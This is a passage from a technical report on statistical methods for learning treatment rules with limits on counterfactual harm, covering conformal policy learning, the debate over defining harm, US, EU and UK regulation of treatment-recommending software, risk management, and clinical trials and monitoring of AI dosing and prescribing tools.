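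With a limit of 0.05, the pessimistic and conservative rules recommended the procedure about as often as the doctors had used it, but for different patients, and estimated survival was higher. With a limit of 0.02, these two rules cut the estimated harm rate substantially but recommended the procedure for far fewer patients. The rules that assumed independent outcomes, or a correlation of at least 0.1, recommended a moderate number of procedures and kept estimated survival relatively high. The doctors' choices had an estimated harm rate of 5.5 to 7.9%, depending on the assumption.

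All these harm rates are predictions from the same kind of regression that produced the rules, and following up patients could not verify them. The worst-case limit is also most restrictive for patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. If the chance of survival is near 50% on either treatment, the highest possible harm rate is near 50%, regardless of how many patients the treatment actually harms.

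To motivate their method, Wu and colleagues cite PROWESS, a trial that randomised 1,690 patients with severe sepsis to the drug Xigris or a placebo. Xigris lowered 28-day mortality from 31% to about 25% and raised the rate of serious bleeding by 1.5 percentage points. But bleeding is a separate adverse outcome, so a limit on the expected adverse loss would address it directly. The manufacturer withdrew Xigris in 2011, and the US Food and Drug Administration notice that Wu and colleagues cite attributes the withdrawal to the drug's failure to show a survival benefit rather than to bleeding. The counterfactual harm rate for mortality in PROWESS could be anything from 0 to about 25%, the share of patients who died on the drug.

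### Conformal policy learning

The rules above meet their limits only if the outcome models are accurate. Jin and Egami avoid this requirement with conformal policy learning, which tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm each patient. A patient gets the treatment only if the data give enough evidence against that hypothesis. In a trial with equal allocation, the method works as follows.

1. **Fit the models.** Use one part of the data to estimate m₁(x) and m₀(x). Score each patient by her expected gain divided by her highest possible harm rate, min( m₀(x), 1 − m₁(x) ).
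2. **Assign proxy labels.** In the other part, flag every patient who might be a case of harm: treated patients who did not recover and control patients who did. Anyone whom treatment would harm gets a flag in either arm, and so do many others.
3. **Calibrate selectively.** Where the models predict fewer flags among treated patients, keep only the treated patients. Elsewhere, keep only the controls. This removes unnecessary flags, and about half the patients remain.
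4. **Compute a p-value for the new patient.** Count the flagged patients whose scores are at least as high as hers, add one, and divide by the number of retained patients plus one.
5. **Decide.** Treat her if the p-value is at most α and the models predict a gain.

For example, suppose 400 patients remain after step 3 and α = 0.05. If 12 flagged patients score at least as high as the new patient, her p-value is 13/401 = 0.032 and she gets the treatment. If 24 do, her p-value is 25/401 = 0.062 and she gets the control.

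To see why this limits harm, suppose the flags marked exactly the patients whom treatment would harm. The new patient comes from the same population as the retained ones, so if treatment would harm her, she is equally likely to occupy any position among the harmed patients. The probability that she is harmed and has a p-value of at most α is therefore at most α. Real flags mark every harmed patient and some others, and the extra flags can only raise the p-value and make treatment less likely.

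The guarantee for a randomised trial is therefore exact at any sample size, however poor the models:

P( the new patient gets the treatment and it harms her ) ≤ α

Inaccurate models only make the method treat fewer people or choose them less well. If the models become accurate as the data grow, the rule's benefit approaches the highest possible under a worst-case harm limit. Trials with unequal allocation need weights, but the guarantee remains exact.

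With observational data, the analyst must estimate the weights. Jin and Egami adjust them so that the retained patients resemble the full sample in estimated harm. The guarantee is then the large-sample one mentioned earlier, which requires no hidden confounding and either an accurate propensity model or accurate outcome models.

In this method, α serves as the tolerance τ, not as a certificate's error level. It bounds the probability of harm averaged over datasets and patients, so a rule learned from any one dataset may harm more than a share α of patients. The harm rate is a share of all patients, including those the rule does not treat. If a rule treats only 10% of patients, α = 0.05 allows it to harm half of those it treats.

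To get a certificate, a hospital could combine the proxy labels with the held-out tests described earlier. In a trial with equal allocation, it would fix a rule, count the flagged patients among those retained whom the rule would treat, and give each a weight of 2. The weighted average is at least as large as the harm rate, so an upper confidence bound on that average also bounds the harm rate.

### Experiments with conformal policy learning

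Jin and Egami simulated trials with 500 to 2,000 patients, setting α = 0.10 and averaging over 200 runs. Their method kept the harm rate just under 10% even when it lacked some important covariates. Three competitors, including the method of Li, Zheng and colleagues, far exceeded the limit. The comparison put that method at a disadvantage because the simulated potential outcomes had the strongest possible negative correlation, which violates its main assumption. In simulated observational data, conformal policy learning sometimes exceeded its limit moderately when both the propensity model and the outcome models were wrong.

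The real-data example uses an experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which ChatGPT talked with people who believed a conspiracy theory and either tried to persuade them out of it or discussed something neutral. Jin and Egami counted a final belief score below 50 out of 100 as a good outcome, so a person was harmed if she would have scored below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. They set α = 0.025 and tested the rules on 667 people.

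| Rule | People treated | Estimated upper bound on harm rate (standard error) | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.92% (1.11) | 27.4% |
| Conformal, aiming for most benefit | 605 | 2.47% (0.94) | 25.4% |
| Conformal, aiming to treat most people | 615 | 2.07% (0.86) | 25.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.10% (0.02) | 10.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The conformal rules kept most of the benefit, but the standard errors are too large for the test to confirm that the harm rate is below 2.5%, so that assurance comes from the theorem. The example also shows how much good covariates can lower the upper limit on harm. Without them, the highest possible harm rate from treating everyone would be about 10%, the share of people with a good outcome after the neutral conversation. With covariates such as people's initial beliefs, the estimate of that limit was 3.9%.

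### The size of the harm

Conformal policy learning handles only yes-or-no outcomes. For an outcome such as HbA1c, a harm rate counts a patient who does slightly worse the same as one who does much worse. Chaoge, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints*, therefore also limit the harm quantity, which is the average loss among harmed patients multiplied by their share of the population:

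harm quantity of π = E[ π(X) · max( y(0) − y(1), 0 ) ]

To estimate the share of patients harmed, they assume that one unrecorded trait, such as physiological resilience, shifts a patient's outcome in the same direction under both treatments. They acknowledge that no data can test this assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Suppose treatment improves an outcome by 0.1 on average and the outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both arms. Treatment then harms nobody under the shared-trait model, but it harms 47% of patients if the two potential outcomes are independent.

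The learned rules also exceeded their limits when the model was correct. On infant data with simulated outcomes, a rule with a limit of 0.03 had a true harm rate of 0.050. On twin data, a rule with a limit of 0.02 had a rate of 0.046. Both rates were still well below the 0.138 and 0.092 for rules with no limit. Chaoge and colleagues attribute the excess to estimation error and suggest using an upper confidence bound in future work.

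### Repeated treatment decisions

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to long series of decisions. Reinforcement learning searches for a rule that maximises total numerical reward over time. For each recorded decision, the method first estimates the probability that the chosen treatment led to a worse outcome than a reference treatment would have. It multiplies this probability by a penalty β, subtracts the result from the recorded outcome and runs a standard learning algorithm on the adjusted data. To estimate the probability, the user has to specify the correlation ρ between a patient's potential outcomes.

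They tested the method on monthly HIV data covering five years and 8,916 patients. The paper calls the dataset real-world, but the patients are synthetic. The learning algorithm chose among four combinations of drug types, one of which was the reference.

| Policy | Outcome (higher is better) | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| With harm penalty (β from 3 to 7) | 4.901 to 5.701 | 0.065 to 0.130 |
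| Treatment in the data | 3.345 | 0.383 |

The penalty cut the harm rate by at least half and reduced the outcome by 6 to 19%. Li, Wu and Shi present results for ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1 as a sensitivity analysis. The harm rate depends on ρ in their formula, but they report identical harm rates for the comparison policies at all three values. They apparently did not recompute these figures, so the analysis doesn't show how sensitive the comparison is to ρ.

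The method's theorem guarantees that the learned policy's harm approaches that of the best policy for the chosen penalty, but the method does not enforce a limit on this harm, which may be high. A user who wants a specific limit would have to find a penalty that achieves it.

### Should counterfactual harm guide treatment?

Much of the dispute concerns an example that Mueller and Pearl published in 2023. In it, a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. Among women, it saves 28% and harms nobody. Among men, it saves 49% and kills 21% who would otherwise have lived. Mueller and Pearl could determine these shares only because they combined a trial with data on people who had chosen their own treatment.

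Supporters of counterfactual harm think the difference between the sexes matters. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that any definition of harm based only on what actually happens will miss harmful actions in some situations. They also prove that standard learning algorithms, which do not reason about counterfactuals, are bound to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in the environment.

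*The Application Matters* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that some authors read "first, do no harm" as support for this view, taking it to mean that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In the example, treatment saves 2.33 men for each one it kills, so a doctor who considers a death she causes three times as bad as one she fails to prevent would withhold treatment from men. A harm-rate limit also implies such a weight, equal to 1 + β.

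Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether medicine should use this definition. They contrast it with interventionist harm, which depends only on what researchers can observe in experiments. Treatment is harmful to a group in this sense if its members do worse on average with it than without it. Men and women then have equally strong reasons to accept the treatment. Mueller and Pearl objected to the suggestion that a rational decision maker might ignore counterfactuals entirely, and Sarvet and Stensrud replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024).

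The case for the interventionist view is strong when nobody can tell in advance which men the treatment will kill. Withholding it from 100 men prevents 21 deaths and causes 49, so 28 more men die. A man who knows only that he is male would improve his chance of survival by accepting it. If recovery depends partly on chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened to a particular patient on the other treatment.

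Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) take a middle position in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*. They accept that large programmes will harm some people, and use potential harm to decide who should be treated first. They consider it uncontroversial that women in the example should come before men if there is not enough treatment for everyone. But treating 100 people saves a net 28 lives, whether they are men or women, so someone who takes the interventionist view has no reason to prefer women.

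Their ranking divides the expected gain by the highest possible harm rate, which can place patients with more to gain below patients with less. In one of their examples, the best treatment would raise the chance of a good outcome from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. Dividing the gains of 50 and 40 percentage points by the highest possible harm rates of 15% and 5% gives scores of 3.3 and 8. The second group therefore ranks first, although its members gain less and are already better off.

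The harm rate also depends on which treatment counts as the control. If all the men in Mueller and Pearl's example already receive the treatment, stopping it would harm 49% of them and save 21%. A strict limit on counterfactual harm would therefore forbid both starting the treatment in untreated men and stopping it in treated men.

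## What regulators require of software that recommends treatments

A developer who offers clinics software containing a treatment rule may be subject to medical device law, and may have to prove much more than a limit on average harm. In the United States, whether the law applies depends largely on what data the software uses and how it presents its recommendation. In the European Union, nearly all software that informs treatment decisions counts as a medical device.

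### When a rule is a medical device in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that exemption in a non-binding guidance document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on 29 January 2026. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

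1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. She can review the basis of each recommendation herself, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

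A rule that chooses between lispro mix and glargine from HbA1c, weight and a blood pressure reading taken at a visit would meet the first two criteria. It would not meet both if it used readings from a continuous glucose monitor, because FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. FDA (2026) gives two relevant examples of devices: software that checks such readings every 30 minutes for possible hypoglycaemia and notifies the doctor, and a calculator that tells patients how much insulin to take before a meal. The calculator is a device because its users are not professionals and the decision is urgent. The calculator in the Seldonian insulin experiment would therefore be a device too.

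The third criterion is hard for a treatment rule to meet because the rule returns only one treatment. FDA accepts a ranked list of options as support for a decision but regards a specific treatment output as a directive. Under the 2026 guidance, however, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as softer than the 2022 version. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

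The insulin rule is a doubtful case, because DURABLE could only randomise patients for whom both insulins were reasonable choices. A developer could avoid the problem by showing both insulins in ranked order, with the expected HbA1c and hypoglycaemia for each. But the certificate assumes that every patient gets the top-ranked insulin, so the actual rate of hypoglycaemia could exceed the limit if doctors often pick the other one.

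For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, data and validation results, along with the patient's inputs and a note of any that are missing. Two of its examples are similar programs that rank drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

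Doctors can follow a short decision tree to see why it recommends a treatment. FDA doesn't rule out complex or proprietary software, but a forest of 500 trees would need some other way to explain each recommendation. In a mammography example, the software counts as a device partly because doctors cannot tell which variables mattered most. FDA also excludes time-critical decisions, since people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have no time to check them. Choosing a patient's first insulin is rarely time-critical.

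If the rule is a device, there is less official advice on evidence than one might expect. In January 2025, FDA published a 67-page draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers the whole life of a product, including risks, data and the user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*). FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026 (JD Supra, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*), but the decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still refers readers to the withdrawn guidance.

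### Changing a rule after authorisation

Developers will want to relearn a rule as data accumulate, but a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission to FDA. A predetermined change control plan removes that requirement for changes FDA has approved in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the final guidance of August 2025, which applies to the three main routes to market: premarket approval, 510(k) clearance (for devices similar to an existing one) and De Novo classification (for new types of device with low or moderate risk). The plan describes the intended changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

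A plan for the insulin rule could fix the permitted characteristics, the tolerance τ and the held-out test, and allow a new rule each year if it passes. If the developer tests five updates at an error level of α = 0.10 each, the chance of certifying at least one bad rule could be as high as 50%. Testing each at 0.02 keeps that chance to at most 10%. In the running example, with 1,000 held-out patients and a tolerance of 0.10, this stricter level lowers the maximum number of events allowed among matching patients from 40 to 35.

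Each update also needs fresh held-out patients, who become hard to find once clinics use the rule. If nearly everyone gets the recommended insulin, the records contain little information about any rule that would recommend the other insulin. The plan should therefore explain how comparison data will be collected, for example by continuing to randomise some patients. Extending the rule to people with type 1 diabetes would change the intended use and require a new submission.

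### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for treatment decisions, and it has no exemption for recommendations that a doctor can review. Such software is in class IIa by default, class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Class IIb seems a reasonable starting point for an insulin treatment rule, since severe hypoglycaemia can put someone in hospital. All three classes require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale.

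The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. This requirement fits poorly with a method that maximises benefit by allowing as much harm as its limit permits. In the simulation by Doubleday and colleagues, the loosest limits added harm but almost no benefit. A manufacturer could not defend that harm just by showing that the rule met its limit.

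Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body is high-risk. A rule learned from data probably counts as an AI system even if it is a tree with three questions. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Fixing τ and α before looking at the held-out data would suit that requirement well, although the Act lets the provider choose the values.

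These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to August 2028.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicate duties it will limit |
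| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under device law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin to apply to AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission may limit a duty only where product law already gives equal or better protection. Manufacturers will go through a single conformity assessment under device law that includes the AI requirements.

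The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems on the market before August 2028 only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except for systems intended for public authorities. It is unclear whether relearning the cut-offs of a tree counts as such a change. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This provision is a counterpart to FDA's change control plans.

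The overlap between the two laws may not last. In the negotiations over the amendment, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into product law, but the Council preferred parallel duties and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, which represents the industry's view. The Commission had already proposed a revision of device law in December 2025. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that the revision would make the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices. The Parliament's health committee has approved its own version. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress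 report by the Council of the EU (2026).

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software intended for treatment, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces them. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The EU's proposed revision of those rules would bring them closer to current British policy, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*.

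### Risk management under ISO 14971

Manufacturers in all these places generally follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a recommendation that is wrong for the patient. A hazardous situation is one in which someone is exposed to a hazard, such as when a doctor prescribes a treatment based on that recommendation. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

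The manufacturer first writes a plan with criteria for acceptable risk, for which the standard sets no numerical limits. It then lists the hazards in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training last. It has to judge the remaining risks, called residual risks, both individually and together, and keep the records in a risk management file.

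The tolerance τ can be an acceptability criterion for one harm at one level of severity, and the upper confidence bound can be evidence that the rule meets that criterion. The error level α belongs in the test protocol.

Suppose the adverse loss is 1 if a patient has any glucose reading below 54 mg/dL within 24 weeks, that this happens to 12% of patients on lispro mix and 7% on glargine, and that the tolerance is 0.10. Most of the harm this tolerance allows would occur even if everyone received glargine, so the file should also report the excess over giving everyone glargine. For a rule that meets the limit, that excess is at most 3 percentage points.

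A certificate covers only part of what belongs in the file.

| Hazardous situation | Does the certificate cover it? | Other measures or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes the recommended insulin and her glucose falls below 54 mg/dL | Yes, on average over patients and within 24 weeks | Separate limits for high-risk groups |
| She loses consciousness | Only as one more event, no worse than a reading of 53 | A separate limit, or data from larger studies |
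| The software receives HbA1c in the wrong unit | No | Unit and range checks, software tests |
| A doctor uses the rule for someone with type 1 diabetes | No | An eligibility check, tests with users |
| A doctor follows a recommendation despite a warning in the patient's notes | No | A display of the inputs and reasons, training |

The unit error is easy to make because many laboratories report HbA1c in mmol/mol, where 8.0% is 64. The simple rule from the first section gives lispro mix at 9.0% or more. If the software reads 64 as a percentage, it will recommend lispro mix, as it will for every other patient whose result arrives in mmol/mol. A clinic that sends all its results this way would put everyone on lispro mix, and 12% of its patients would have a low reading. The certificate for the rule would still be correct, but the software would not be following that rule.

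### Where regulators already use confidence bounds

In its decision-support guidance, FDA asks developers to describe their validation results but sets no limit on harm and no confidence level. It has set both for other products. In 2008, it asked manufacturers of new type 2 diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in cardiovascular events. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was still above 1.3, the manufacturer had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. FDA withdrew the diabetes guidance in 2020.

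This requirement set a high-probability bound on an adverse outcome, with a tolerance of 1.8 on the ratio and a one-sided error level of 2.5%. Everyone in the treated group received the drug, so there was no search over treatment rules before the test.

FDA's rules for integrated continuous glucose monitors, which can send readings to insulin pumps, apply the same statistics to measurement error, which is a cause of harm rather than a harm itself. When a monitor reads below 70 mg/dL, the reading must be within 15 mg/dL of the true blood glucose more than 85% of the time, and the manufacturer must show this with 95% confidence. In this report's notation, the loss is a reading that is off by more than 15 mg/dL, τ is 0.15 and α is 0.05.

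These precedents suggest that a reviewer would understand a certificate for a treatment rule, but not that the reviewer would accept it as sufficient.

### An assurance argument for the insulin rule

An assurance argument consists of a safety claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. Suppose a manufacturer has learned a rule for choosing between the two insulins and tested it on 1,000 held-out patients from a trial with equal allocation.

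The claim is that at most 10% of adults aged 30 to 80 with type 2 diabetes who are starting insulin after at least two oral drugs will have a glucose reading below 54 mg/dL within 24 weeks if they receive the insulin that the rule recommends.

Of the held-out patients whose treatment matched the rule, 40 had such a reading. This gives an estimated rate of 8%, with an exact upper bound of 9.8% at an error level of 10%. The manufacturer should not present that error level as a 90% probability that the claim is true.

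| Assumption | Evidence that must support it |
|---|---|
| The held-out patients had no influence on the candidate rules, their order or τ | A dated analysis plan, and access records showing when the team first saw the outcomes |
| The trial assigned treatment at random with known probabilities | Randomisation records and a comparison of the two arms |
| The trial recorded nearly all low readings, equally well in both arms | The same glucose monitoring in both arms, an audit of a sample, and a cautious count of missing outcomes |
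| Future patients have the same risks as trial participants with the same characteristics | A comparison of the two populations, reweighting where they differ, and a check on hidden differences |
| Clinics adjust insulin doses as the trial did | A dosing protocol in the instructions, staff training and records of actual doses |
| The software implements the certified rule | Tests of every branch and unit, and identical recommendations for all 1,000 held-out patients |
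| Doctors follow the recommendations | Tests with users, then a trial of the software in practice and monitoring after launch |

The certificate's last assumption, that everyone follows the rule, conflicts with what regulators want from doctors. The FDA exempts software only if doctors can exercise their own judgement, and the AI Act requires that people can override a high-risk system. If doctors override 10% of recommendations, all of those patients could in principle have a low reading, so the upper bound rises from 9.8% to 19.8%. The overrides may well make treatment safer, since doctors have information the software lacks, but the held-out test cannot show this.

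The argument needs separate support for severe hypoglycaemia, for patients at high risk, and for the benefit that justifies the remaining harm. Evidence on severe episodes would have to come from studies larger than DURABLE. Without that evidence, the manufacturer should say that it has certified a limit only on low glucose readings.

ISO 14971 makes a manufacturer's top management responsible for the policy behind its criteria for acceptable risk. Management should not leave the choice of τ, the limit on adverse outcomes, to the statisticians. Diabetes specialists and patients can judge how bad a low glucose reading is and how much HbA1c improvement would make up for it, while the statisticians calculate how much improvement each candidate limit would sacrifice. A hospital that builds the rule for its own use needs a committee with equivalent responsibility.

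The risk management plan should record the decision before anyone sees the held-out outcomes. For this rule, it would define the event and the 24-week period, give the event rates of 12% under lispro mix and 7% under the other insulin, and note that a limit of 10% allows as much harm as giving lispro mix to a random 60% of patients. It should also list the other limits the committee considered, with the benefit given up per event avoided at each, and explain the choice of α. The people who approved the decision should sign and date it. If no rule passes and the committee later raises τ to 0.12, the file should keep both limits and the reason for the change. The new test would need patients whose outcomes nobody on the team has seen.

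## Clinical trials and monitoring after a rule is in use

A certificate computed from past data predicts what would happen if every patient received the recommended treatment. A prospective trial measures what happens when doctors have access to the rule, including the effects of software errors, overrides and dosing habits. It also needs no inverse-probability weights, because patients in one arm receive care guided by the rule.

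Comparisons within past records cannot replace such a trial. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that patients died in hospital less often when their care matched a learned rule for starting vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. The rule may well be good, but hidden confounding could also explain the result, since patients whose illness took a familiar course may have been more likely both to survive and to get the treatment the rule recommends.

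### Randomising between the rule and usual care

In the simplest design, investigators randomly assign each new patient to rule-guided care or usual care. Before the trial, they define the adverse loss as a safety endpoint and choose the largest excess over usual care they would accept. Suppose 7% of patients have a low glucose reading under usual care, and the investigators want to rule out an excess of 3 percentage points. If the rule adds no harm, they need about 900 patients per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out that excess at a one-sided error level of 5%.

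Doctors who see the rule's advice for some patients may start treating their other patients the same way. Randomising whole hospitals avoids this but requires more patients. If each hospital contributes 100 patients and the correlation between outcomes in the same hospital is only 0.01, they provide about as much information as 50 independent patients.

When doctors override the rule, the trial tests a mixture of the rule and their own judgement. Suppose 12% of patients would have a low reading if doctors always followed the rule, against 7% under usual care. If doctors follow it for a random half of their patients, the rate in the trial will be about 9.5%, which is below a tolerance of 10%. If they later trust the software more and follow it 90% of the time, the rate will rise to 11.5%, with no change in the rule or the patients. Investigators should therefore record every recommendation,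 what the doctor did instead and why.

In the INSPIRE trials of antibiotic prescribing, doctors often overrode the software's recommendations. The software used regression trees to estimate each patient's risk of a drug-resistant infection. If a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic for someone whose risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard one, and the doctor could refuse for any reason. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) examines the cancer patients in these trials. The software classed more than 95% of those with pneumonia as low-risk for MRSA, and a similar share for *Pseudomonas*, two of the bacteria it assessed. Yet 60% received an extended-spectrum antibiotic, down from 72% before the prompts. The safety results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if doctors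 always complied.

### From 16 patients to 92 hospitals

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested an insulin-dosing system called RL-DITR. They built it from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in China. One part predicts a patient's blood glucose, and the other learns doses by trying them out on those predictions and by imitating what doctors had prescribed. In a trial, 16 inpatients received doses guided by the system for five days, and doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the trial defined as an episode needing clinical intervention.

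There was no comparison arm, and these patients had come into hospital to get their glucose under control, so many would probably have improved anyway. The absence of severe episodes is weak evidence too. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that n patients all escape the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

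| Patients, none with the event | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A true risk of one in six over five days would be alarming, and this trial could not exclude it.

Some of the same doctors then ran a randomised trial of an insulin-dosing system, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The trial assigned 75 inpatients at three Chinese hospitals to the system and 74 to senior endocrinologists, again for five days. Glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 points, so the system met the trial's criterion of being at most 6 points worse. Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so this trial,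 unlike INSPIRE, came very close to testing the rule itself.

Neither arm had a severe episode, but with 75 patients on the system, the risk could still be as high as 3.9%. The 6-point margin applied to time in range, and the trial set no corresponding limit on hypoglycaemia. Detecting a doubling of severe episodes from 1% to 2% of patients would take about 2,300 patients per arm.

The wider evidence on insulin is no stronger. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and found only seven randomised trials, one of them with six participants. None reported an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but most were too small and short to detect one. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* rates five of its 11 randomised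 trials as at high risk of bias and the other six as raising some concerns.

Many dosing studies also measure a substitute for harm, such as drug levels. *From prediction to practice* describes a randomised study of an algorithm for dosing tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection but can damage the kidneys. In 62 liver-transplant recipients, drug levels were far from the target on 24.2% of days with the algorithm, compared with 38.4% without it, and adverse events did not increase. Better drug levels should mean less kidney damage, but 62 patients are too few to confirm it. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of dosing for a common blood thinner, recommends trials large enough to compare bleeding, clots and deaths directly.

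The PETRUSHKA tool ranks antidepressants for each patient, using models built from trial data and health records together with the patient's preferences about side effects. *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool that randomised 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Within eight weeks, 22 of 241 patients (9%) in the tool's arm had stopped their drug because of adverse events, compared with 39 of 252 (16%) under usual care.

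For the tool's arm, the exact upper bound at α = 0.10 is about 12%. If the data were complete, that would be a certificate for the tool as doctors and patients used it. But the analysis left out 30 of the 271 people assigned to the tool, some because they turned out to be ineligible. If all 30 had stopped because of adverse events, the rate would have been 19%. The trial was also not double-blind, and patients who know that a tool picked their drug may put up with more side effects before stopping it.

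The INSPIRE trials are far larger, with 580,446 patients in all. The trial on abdominal infections randomised 92 hospitals. In *INSPIRE Trial*, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2025) found that the prompts cut the use of extended-spectrum antibiotics by 35% compared with routine practice. The risk is that the narrower drug fails to treat an infection, but transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly.

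Even at this scale, finding no significant difference does not set a limit on harm. Among the cancer patients with pneumonia, 7.6% of the prompt group and 6.8% of the routine group died in hospital during the intervention period. Before the prompts, the rates were 8.8% and 8.6%. Chance alone could easily explain the later gap, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, and would be wider if it allowed for differences between hospitals. The data therefore do not exclude two extra deaths per 100 patients.

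A much larger test of an individualised rule is planned in intensive care. Trials had found no average difference between higher and lower oxygen targets for critically ill adults. Buell, Self and colleagues (2024) used data from one of those trials to train a model that predicts which target is better for each patient, and validated it in another. The Health Research Council of New Zealand describes a programme that will refine a model of this kind and then test it in a new trial with more than 24,000 patients.

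### Checking for harm more than once

A clinic that has adopted a rule will want to check it every month rather than wait for thousands of outcomes. The bounds in the held-out test assume a single look at the data, and each additional look increases the probability of a false result by chance.

Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients a month under the rule, and the true adverse loss is exactly at the tolerance of 0.10. Each month the clinic counts all events so far and raises an alarm if the probability of a count at least that high is 5% or less. Over 12 months, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly one in six. If the clinic keeps checking indefinitely, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Repeated checking can also make a bad rule look safe. A team that recalculates its upper bound every month and declares success the first time the bound falls below τ will certify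 bad rules too often.

Group-sequential boundaries fix this by spreading the error level over a planned series of looks. Of the two classic versions, Pocock's requires about the same strength of evidence at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires overwhelming evidence at early looks and, by the last, close to what a single-look test would require. In the clinic's case, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary means raising the alarm whenever there are 20 more events than expected.

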